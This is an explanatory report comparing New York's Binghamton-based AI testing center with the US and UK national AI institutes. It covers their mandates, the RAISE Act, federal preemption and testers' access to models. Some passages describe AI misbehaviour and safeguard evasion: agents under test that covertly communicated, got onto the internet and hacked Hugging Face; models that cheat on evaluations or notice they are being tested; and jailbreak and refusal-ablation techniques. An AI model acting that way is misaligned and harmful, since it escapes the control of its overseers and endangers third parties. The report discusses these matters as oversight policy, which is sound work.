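# A US State AI Testing Center Compared with National AI Safety Institutes

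## What the New York center and the national institutes are

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) is a research center at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Its work includes testing advanced artificial intelligence systems independently of the companies that make them. Governor Kathy Hochul launched it on November 10, 2026. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said in the launch announcement, SUNY's *Governor Hochul Declares NY Will Lead the Nation in AI Science* (2026).

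The United States and Britain set up national bodies for this kind of work three years before the New York center launched. The American one, in the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The launch raises the question of what a single state's testing center can do that the national bodies do not.

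Hochul's answer at the launch was that New York is leading "while the federal government fails to act". This is wrong about testing, because CAISSI evaluates models too, but it makes more sense about rules. CAISSI is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says that it deals with developers, the companies that train and release AI models, through voluntary agreements. New York has a law, the RAISE Act, whose duties on frontier developers begin on January 1, 2027. But a law that makes a company publish its safety plans does not by itself give the state's testers access to the company's models, and a listener could easily think the governor was promising both publication and access.

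### What it means to test a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Because that standard keeps changing, legislators who want to regulate frontier models need something they can measure, and New York's legislators chose the amount of computation used in training. The RAISE Act sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication), according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to reach it. The threshold is only a rough measure of ability, and it becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more out of the same amount of computation.

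An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. To test whether a model can break into a computer, for example, a tester might set up an isolated machine running a web server with one known flaw and hide a secret phrase in a file that only an intruder could read. The model gets a command line and an instruction to find the phrase. A short script compares the model's answer with the real phrase, so nobody has to judge the attempt. If the model succeeds in 7 of 20 runs, it scores 35 percent.

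Security specialists call this sort of exercise a capture-the-flag task. Even for a task this small, the score is open to dispute, because better tools or more attempts might have raised it. The model might also have found the phrase by a shortcut, such as looking up a published solution, in which case the 35 percent would be a poor measure of its ability to break into systems. NIST lists a research post by CAISI staff on this problem, titled "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

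Testers may also want to know how well a model's safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers add to make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A model that is able to attack the server may still refuse when a user asks it to. To evaluate the safeguards, testers rephrase the request, present it as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and they record how much work it takes before the model complies. The New York center's researchers plan to study safeguards too. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists among their questions whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy.

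In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers examine a model before its developer releases it to the public, while the developer can still fix the problems they find. The American and British institutes did this together in 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the developer Anthropic. Before release, only the developer has the model, so testers need either its consent or a legal power to demand access. After release, they mostly need neither, because they can buy the same access as any customer or, if the model is open-weight, download its trained parameters and run it themselves. CAISSI has assessed one such open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. A center that is independent of developers may therefore still be unable to test a model until its public release.

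### From a university center to a statewide testing effort

Hochul first announced the New York center on January 21, 2026, before its launch, as the Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Its funding included $25 million from SUNY and $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton alumnus who co-founded Bloomberg LP.

At that time, Hochul announced a university research center. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) gives its goal as foundational technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI models. Hochul spoke of giving New Yorkers confidence in AI, "particularly in public sector applications". SUNY and Binghamton promised an immediate national search for a leader and faculty. The announcement also committed Binghamton to a rebranding that would make SUNY's name and logo more prominent, a sign of how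 much the announcement was about higher education. Testing came up only in remarks by the donor, Secunda, who wanted research that could "test systems, measure performance, and explain how advanced models behave".

The university described the center in the same way over the following months. By June it had added "New York" to the start of the center's name, but Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* listed the priorities as new technical work on safety and security, recruiting talented people to Binghamton, and research partnerships built around Empire AI, the state's shared computing program for universities. The priorities did not include work on frontier models. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* explained that the center was a research arm and not a data center.

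In November, independent testing of frontier systems moved to the top of the list of ways the center would pursue its mission, ahead of foundational research. Instead of bringing people to Binghamton, as planned in January, the center would now be a statewide network of more than 80 scientists who stay at their home institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026), although the state still intends to recruit nationally.

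The center also gained two interim co-directors: Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research. Both are prominent computer scientists, and neither works at Binghamton or elsewhere in SUNY. Their interim titles suggest that the search SUNY promised in January had not yet produced a permanent director.

The last addition may matter most for the comparison with national bodies. At the state's request, the center will work with DIGIT, the new state office that registers large frontier developers under the RAISE Act. In January the center had no announced connection to any regulator.

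The center's people and stated purpose are new, but its founding gift is the one from January and its computing comes from an existing program. For now, the center is closer to a network with a home base than to a building full of testers, though *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) calls it the state's own testing facility. Its focus may still shift. Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* includes an item on a conference that gathered experts to sharpen that focus.

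### The national bodies and their changing names

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, days after the president signed an executive order on AI, and placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and presented the change as a turn away from regulation. The center kept its testing work. It is now assigned unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also assigned to assess foreign models, including by searching for hidden backdoors. It must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"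 of American technology, an unusual duty for a testing body.

The center took its present name, CAISSI, in the second half of 2026. NIST lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, under the name CAISI, so the old name was still in use after that date. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general topic page on AI, had its new title by September 30, 2026, when NIST last modified it. The page is evidence of a change of vocabulary across the agency but does not record the renaming of the center, so September 30 is only the nearest official marker. The center had its new name by October. Only the wording seems to have changed. CAISSI's tasks read much as they did in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organizations that use AI, still has its old name.

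AISI grew out of a task force the British government formed in the spring of 2023 to study the most advanced models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and would not focus on freedom of speech.

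Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names within a few months of each other in 2025, whereas Hochul put it at the center of her launch. The subject matter differs less than the wording. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon is much the same whichever word is used. Privacy is more likely to be a real difference, since CBS News lists it among the New York researchers' questions and CAISI's list of demonstrable risks does not include it.

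### In what sense New York is first

Officials and reporters have called the center a first in several ways, and the claims differ enough that some fail and one holds.

Hochul's office made the boldest claim in January, writing in an announcement published by SUNY that no American public university had ever had an "independent AI research center" before this one. Other centers contradict this. The University of California, Berkeley, which is public, has had a Center for Human-Compatible AI since 2016, and it does technical research on AI safety. Penn State has a Center for Socially Responsible Artificial Intelligence, which conducts and funds research on responsible ways to build and use AI. SUNY itself had launched the INSPIRE Center in May 2024 to expand AI research for the public good across four campuses, including Binghamton.

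Whether the claim holds depends on the meaning of "independent", which the officials did not define. If it means independent of AI companies, Berkeley's center arguably fits the description too, and did so earlier. If it means independent of government, Binghamton's center fits poorly, because the governor announced it and the state university system helps pay for it. Binghamton's own staff called it "one of the nation's first centers aimed at ethical AI research", a description that is hard to dispute but not very informative.

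By November both the center and the claim had changed. Hochul's office now described a "first-of-its-kind statewide effort" in AI science and safety. At the launch Hochul went further and spoke of "a first in the nation AI research institute", as quoted in News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026). News 12's reporters narrowed this to what Hochul calls the first *statewide* institute. CBS News called it the first center of its kind in the country. In *New York will independently test AI models*, written for Engadget, Shanklin (2026) left "first" out of the headline and subtitle and wrote only that the center "will check AI companies' work instead of taking their word".

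The claim would be false without the word "statewide", because the US AI Safety Institute, a public body, was testing frontier models in 2024. The word limits the comparison to other states, several of which had AI programs before New York's launch.

California came close in one respect, by planning a public computing cluster for AI research. A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 created a consortium to draw up a framework for building the cluster, called CalCompute. It could one day support model testing, much as Empire AI is to do in New York, but California had not named a body to test frontier models on it.

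Utah instead tests AI products in use, along with the rules that apply to them. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in 2024, can give a company temporary relief from particular state rules so that the company can try out a product under agreed conditions, and the state learns from the results. The office does not measure what general-purpose models can do, such as whether they can break into a server.

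States have also "tested" AI in a looser sense, by having their own employees try it. Pennsylvania ran a yearlong trial of ChatGPT and found that it saved workers an average of eight hours a week, and Arizona gave Google's Gemini to more than 200 staff for four weeks, as StateScoop reported. Those governments wanted to know whether the tools were useful, but a very useful model can still be dangerous when other people use it.

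New York's program can defensibly be called the first of these whose stated purpose includes independent testing of frontier models. That claim is narrower than any the governor made, but it still sets the program apart. It applies only to the program's launch, since Hochul, her office and the reporters who covered the event all described the testing as still to come.

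## Giving a testing body a mandate

A public testing body needs instructions about what to test, and it may also need legal power over the companies whose models it tests. CAISSI, AISI and the New York center all have instructions, but no statute lets any of them order a developer to hand over a model. Executive branches rather than legislatures set up all three. That made them quick to launch but also leaves them easy to redirect, as CAISSI's three names in three years suggest.

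### CAISSI's tasks and the bill to make it permanent

The Commerce Department intends CAISI to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI, according to NIST. So the center is supposed to help companies as well as examine their products. It works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helps industry write voluntary standards, and makes voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators.

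CAISSI's evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks are limited because they are unclassified, and a thorough test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may require classified knowledge of how such weapons work. CAISSI therefore coordinates with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, which have that kind of knowledge. A state university center would have to negotiate for the help that CAISSI gets as part of its mandate.

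Much of CAISI's remaining work concerns other countries. It assesses foreign models, tracks how widely foreign systems spread, opposes foreign regulation of American technology, and is supposed to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. New York has little reason to copy this part of the mandate, and little authority to do so because foreign policy belongs to the federal government.

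Nothing on the list binds developers, so a company can legally decline to sign an agreement with CAISI. The list also binds the government only until a commerce secretary decides to rewrite it.

Congress may stop such rewriting. On June 25, 2026, the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI, and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. An authorization only permits spending, so the center would still depend on Congress for its money each year.

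Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. If it becomes law, no secretary will be able to abolish the center simply by announcing it. Developers might still be free to ignore a permanent center, since Roll Call describes provisions on funding, hiring and the name, but none that would compel a company to cooperate.

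### AISI's mandate without an Act of Parliament

AISI has no statutory basis. It is a unit of a government department, and a British minister can create, rename or close such a unit without Parliament's approval. The government's founding paper of November 2023 assigned it to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety and share its findings with other governments, companies and researchers. The paper stated explicitly that the institute would not be a regulator. Peter Kyle gave it no new powers when he renamed it in 2025.

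Kyle had promised more in November 2024, when he told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate to make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Parliament has passed no such law. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee urged the government to introduce an AI bill, but the committee cannot force it to do so.

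An AI bill could place duties on developers and have an existing regulator enforce them, leaving AISI as it is. AISI's position would change only if the bill established it in law or obliged developers to admit its testers. Parliament could do both in an ordinary Act, since no higher legislature can overrule it. New York's legislature has less freedom because Congress can override state law.

### The New York center and state law

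The New York center has a less formal mandate than its launch suggested. According to the SUNY announcement, Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing are assembling its scientists "at the Governor's direction". *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* reports that the center has state operating and capital support in addition to the SUNY investment and the donations. Legislators may have approved some of that money in the state budget, but an appropriation does not give a body authority over anyone.

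New York's main law on frontier models gives the center no authority either. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention the center. It exempts similar institutions from its duties, namely accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI models, and the Empire AI consortium. The state's economic development law defines Empire AI, but the people who will use its machines to test models appear to have no similar basis in law.

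A public university does not need a special statute to open a research center, so the lack of one is not a legal defect. But without one, the center's researchers deal with developers on the same terms as any other academics.

### What the RAISE Act requires

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, since in her view the bill lacked "adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They replaced the original text and brought the act close to California's law on frontier models, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT.

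The Act covers a company that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A business that only builds products on someone else's model is not covered. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

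Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. CAISSI's focus on weapons and cyberattacks overlaps with most of this definition, but its list of tasks does not name loss of control.

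A framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks, and the report on each new model must summarize how much outside evaluators were involved. The Act doesn't specify who those evaluators must be or how much access they must get. A developer could hire a private firm for a brief review and report that limited involvement without ever contacting the Binghamton center.

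A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow enough to miss events that most people would want the state to know about. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes one such case from July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased internal model, with their usual safeguards switched off. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

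Suppose this happened again in February 2027, with the Act in force. If it injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, three of the Act's four categories of incident would not apply. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI could argue that its agents had exploited a gap in the test setup without deceiving anyone. The state might still learn of the problem, because large developers must send it quarterly summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

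The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or report what the Act requires, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, although DWT describes them as "starting at $1 million". For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill had penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to eWEEK. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

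The state has at least assigned people to enforcement. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that on November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead it. The unit's power over frameworks may be the most useful to a testing center because it lets the state enforce a company's published promises, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

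### Where DIGIT sits and what the center can do for it

Early accounts placed the Act's oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state regulator of banks and insurers. Its placement became less clear in February, when the department's acting superintendent, Asrow (2026), told legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that the governor's budget would create DIGIT as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS".

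Asrow was describing a proposal. The amendments that Hochul signed a month later place the office within DFS and have it report to the superintendent. They don't name DIGIT, but DIGIT is doing the office's work. DFS announced that "its" Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust had opened the registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The early accounts were therefore right that DIGIT is part of DFS for the purposes of the RAISE Act. "Stand-alone" may still describe some of its other work, since Asrow also expected it to be the state's central body for digital safety in general.

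DIGIT has more power over developers than the center does. Large developers must renew their registration with it every two years and pay a share of its costs. It can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register. It can also write regulations, including new reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. A rule requiring developers to open an unreleased model to outside testers would be hard to justify, because the Act refers to requirements for information. A developer would probably challenge it in court.

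DIGIT is short of people, though. It got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. From January the office will receive technical documents from some of the most advanced companies in the world, and the center's scientists could help it understand them.

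Because the center works with DIGIT at the state's request, the state decides what help it wants. The SUNY announcement lists safety frameworks alongside AI systems among the things the researchers will evaluate, which strongly suggests the state wants help reviewing those frameworks. The researchers could check whether a framework's danger thresholds make sense and whether the tests a developer describes could detect the risks it claims to manage, all without access to an unreleased model.

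The center's researchers could also compare a developer's statements with its product. Suppose a company says its safeguards reliably stop its model from helping with cyberattacks on power grids. The researchers buy ordinary access, rephrase the forbidden requests and get usable help in most of their attempts. The attorney general would then have evidence that the statement was false. The Act allows the company to argue in its defense that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but that would be harder to argue if the company repeated the claim after seeing the results.

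Confidential material is harder to share. *§ 1422. Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets DIGIT pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to "other governmental entities", and exempts these reports from the state's public records law. Binghamton can reasonably claim to be a governmental entity because it is part of SUNY, but Columbia and Cornell, where the interim co-directors work, are private universities. DIGIT must also restrict reports about internal models to authorized people. It could perhaps authorize individual scientists, but the Act sets out no procedure for this.

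Sharing with other states may be simpler. Narayan argues that New York could send them confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, without a new law. If so, DIGIT's seemingly odd placement in a banking regulator would be an advantage.

### The federal challenge to state AI laws

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce. It also directed federal agencies to look for ways to withhold grants from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. StateScoop overstates the order's effect when it describes it as banning states from enforcing their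 AI laws, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

DWT considers the RAISE Act a possible prime target. Spangler in September 2026 and StateScoop in November both covered the dispute, but neither reported a federal suit against the act. The administration has not softened its position. A White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Hochul called the president's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

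New York's Act lets DIGIT accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict, so that companies would not have to follow both. If a court strikes down one part of the Act, the rest stays in force.

These provisions would not help much against Congress, which can override state laws on interstate commerce. It has been reluctant to do so thus far, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call reports that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have since drafted a broader framework that includes a permanent federal center, preemption of many state AI laws, and provisions on frontier model safety. This appears to be the draft that StateScoop calls the Great American AI Act, which would authorize $100 million a year for the center. If it passed in that form,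 CAISSI would gain a statute and New York would lose some or all of its own. In mid-November 2026 it was still a discussion draft and had not been formally introduced.

A voluntary safety pact, such as the one Trump sought in September 2026, would not displace state statutes, though it might persuade some members of Congress that state rules are unnecessary.

### Whether a research center is harder to preempt

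Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. This may be a reason for New York to focus on a research center, because Congress can override a state rule about what AI companies must do, while with a center the state is only spending its own money to study products.

If New York passed a law requiring developers to give the center every new model a month before release, Congress could override it with one sentence of federal law. The administration's proposed national framework already calls for preempting state laws that regulate "AI development", according to DWT.

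The law would be at risk even if Congress did nothing. Developers release one model to the whole country, so they would argue that a month's delay for New York was a delay for everyone and an unlawful burden on interstate commerce. That argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that affected farms in many other states. Trade secrets might give developers a better case. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish, because the law took the companies' property without compensation. New York could reduce that risk by keeping the models secret, but it would have to convince a judge that dozens of researchers at separate universities could keep them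 secret.

The center itself is much safer from federal preemption. In the sports betting case *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order state legislatures not to pass laws, and that preemption has to work through federal rules for private parties. A federal law forbidding New York to test AI models at its own university would look like an order to the state. The courts also give states more freedom when they act as buyers or owners than when they regulate. The 2025 executive order excludes a state government's own purchase and use of AI from its proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws. In January, Hochul described the center's purpose partly in terms of public sector applications, and testing the models that state agencies buy would fit within that exclusion.

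This freedom has limits. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a state's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. The justices treated the refusal as a punishment, and so as regulation through purchasing. Federal law might also preempt a refusal by New York to buy from any developer that kept its unreleased models from the center. New York could more easily defend a requirement to test only the products it was about to buy.

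The argument therefore holds for the center's existence but not for its access to unreleased models. Because the center compels nobody, it is hard to preempt, but it cannot make a developer show it such a model. Congress could also cut off access without regulating the center, by forbidding developers to share unreleased models with anyone except federal testers. Such a law would regulate private companies, as *Murphy* requires for preemption.

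Funding is another weak point, because the center's scientists stay at universities that depend on federal research grants. In 2025 the administration used such grants as leverage, freezing funding to Columbia and Cornell in disputes unrelated to AI. A university president might fear another freeze much more than a lawsuit over preemption.

A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent, state-licensed audits and give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop their models, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Mandatory audits could give testers access to the companies, which the center cannot get on its own. But a requirement to admit auditors would regulate private companies, so Congress could override it even if Binghamton supplied all the auditors.

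## Getting access to AI models

A testing body with no legal powers can examine only what developers sell, publish or agree to share, and this affects what its results mean. By questioning a chatbot through an ordinary subscription, testers learn what customers can get out of it today. By putting the same questions to an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, they learn what the model can do, and therefore what someone who stole it could do with it.

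### What each level of access lets testers learn

The lowest level of access is the public product. Testers can see how it responds to ordinary users and how easily they can get around its safeguards. With an API (an interface that lets software send requests automatically), they can make thousands of attempts. But they see only the final output. If a model gives no useful help with a nerve agent, it may lack the chemistry knowledge, it may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its correct answer. The developer can also update the product during a study, and the test questions pass through the developer's servers.

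None of this applies to downloaded open weights. Testers who run a model on their own machines can keep their questions private, repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, and study the activity inside it as it works. They can also remove its safeguards. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) traced refusals in 13 open chat models to one pattern of internal activity in each. With that pattern erased, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. But many developers keep the weights of their strongest models private.

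Research accounts are slightly better than ordinary ones. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in free API credit, and its Trusted Access for Cyber program, announced in February 2026, eases restrictions for security specialists the company has vetted. These accounts save money and reduce interruptions, but they mostly cover products already on sale, and the company decides who gets one.

Testing a model before release gives the developer time to fix problems. However, testers often work on an early version that the developer keeps training, so their results may not fully apply to the released model.

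Testing a version of a model with reduced or removed safeguards helps show whether the model is unable to answer a question or refuses to. Suppose testers ask a released model 100 hard questions about dangerous viruses, and it answers 10 correctly, gets 5 wrong and refuses the other 85. Its score of 10 percent mostly measures refusals. If a version without safeguards answers 80 correctly, the testers know that the model has the knowledge and that the public depends on the safeguards to stop the model from sharing it.

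Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can show that a model took a shortcut or identified its task as a likely test. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, read this text when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and found that the model sometimes wrote that it might be in an evaluation. Testers also need to know whether their questions were in the training data and whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

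Staff placed inside the developer can learn the most. They can read incident logs, follow models that only employees use, and ask engineers about problems an outsider would not know to raise, while an outside tester examines the model the company chose to send.

This order is only rough. A university can spend a year studying the internals of an open-weight model, while METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025.

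### CAISSI's agreements with five developers

CAISSI's agreements give it access to unreleased models and to versions with fewer safeguards. On May 5, 2026, while it was still called CAISI, the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research.

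The center renegotiated its existing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which date from 2024, to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the partnerships "ongoing" and said they reflected updated memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intent that usually aren't legally binding. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* treats the three May agreements as the renegotiated ones. NIST's wording can be read that way, but NIST also calls the three agreements new, which fits the spokesperson's account better.

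By May the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The number is hard to interpret because it appears to include work on models already on sale, and NIST does not break it down by model or give the time spent on each. A two-day check and a two-month investigation could each count as one evaluation. Still, the total is enough to show that developers cooperate regularly.

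NIST says they also "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they sometimes do not. NIST also mentions information-sharing but does not specify whether evaluators can read a model's full reasoning or learn how the company trained it.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. CAISI is assigned unclassified evaluations, but it convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security, through which specialists from other agencies can take part. For example, a weapons scientist from the Energy Department could judge whether a model's answer would help a bomb maker. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but the agreements seem to permit this without guaranteeing it for every model. New York's researchers would need security clearances and secure rooms to run classified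 tests.

### The executive order of June 2026

Four weeks after the May agreements, President Trump created another way for the federal government to get access to unreleased models, this time to test their hacking ability. His executive order of June 2, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests with a threshold score. The director of the National Security Agency, not CAISI, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". According to a law-firm briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. The model then goes to "trusted partners", chosen by the developer and the government together, before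 it reaches the general public.

This sequence seems to have a gap. The 30 days apply to covered models, but officials can't know whether a model is covered until someone has run the secret tests on it. Either the developer gives the government access earlier, or officials rely on the developer's own account of how well its model hacks.

The order explicitly rules out using it to create a mandatory license or permit for new models. But Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts and becoming trusted partners. A state has much less to offer companies that take part or to withhold from those that don't.

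New York could still receive a powerful model under the order before the public does. Covered models may go to state and local authorities, and to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks, so that they can defend their computer systems. But the state would receive the model as a user, and permission to use it to look for holes in a network does not include permission to attack the model's safeguards.

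### What developers give AISI

AISI also depends on agreements with AI companies. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, and AISI reached one with Google DeepMind in December. The government's two memoranda also cover matters such as the use of AI in public services. Levi and colleagues consider AISI's role more institutionalized than the American framework, though still voluntary.

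System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, give a better idea of what the institute receives. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports that AISI got prototype safeguards, the design of the company's monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the monitoring models' written reasoning. Testers who have the policy can look for gaps in it and target them, while an ordinary attacker has to guess where they are. In September 2025 Anthropic described giving both AISI and the American center versions of its system that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. It also let them see the scores its filters assigned to their requests.

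These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in looking open. But the details are specific, and according to them AISI has at least as much access as CAISSI, and also a partial view of internal reasoning.

AISI had worse access at first. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers accepted the idea that governments would test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most had not yet let AISI do so. This was partly because the institute was new and had to show that it could handle confidential models and find things the developers had missed. New York's center is now in a similar position but lacks a national government's backing.

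### New York has no special access yet

No developer has publicly agreed to give the New York center special access, and the RAISE Act does not require developers to do so. The November report *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* names the center's leaders, funders and computing partner, but no AI company.

The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to publish a report when it "deploys" a new model, but making a model available mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it. This would make sharing easier, because a company could let the center test an unreleased model without having to publish the report yet.

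A company reluctant to share its model could cite other wording. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, and the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against sharing a model with more than 80 scientists at separate universities. This argument is weaker than it looks, because testers can usually query a model remotely without receiving the weights.

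For now, the center can use public products, open weights and whatever research accounts its scientists obtain, which is enough for some of its plans. The state wants to recruit specialists in how models work internally, and open weights suit their work. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes Jeannette Wing, one of the interim directors, telling Politico that the field needs new techniques for "swarms of autonomous agents". Her colleagues can build a swarm from open-weight models or ordinary paid accounts.

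### Buying access, and the risk of breaking the rules

The center can buy ordinary access without negotiating. This access lets it test what the public uses, and a developer that does not recognize the account cannot give it special treatment.

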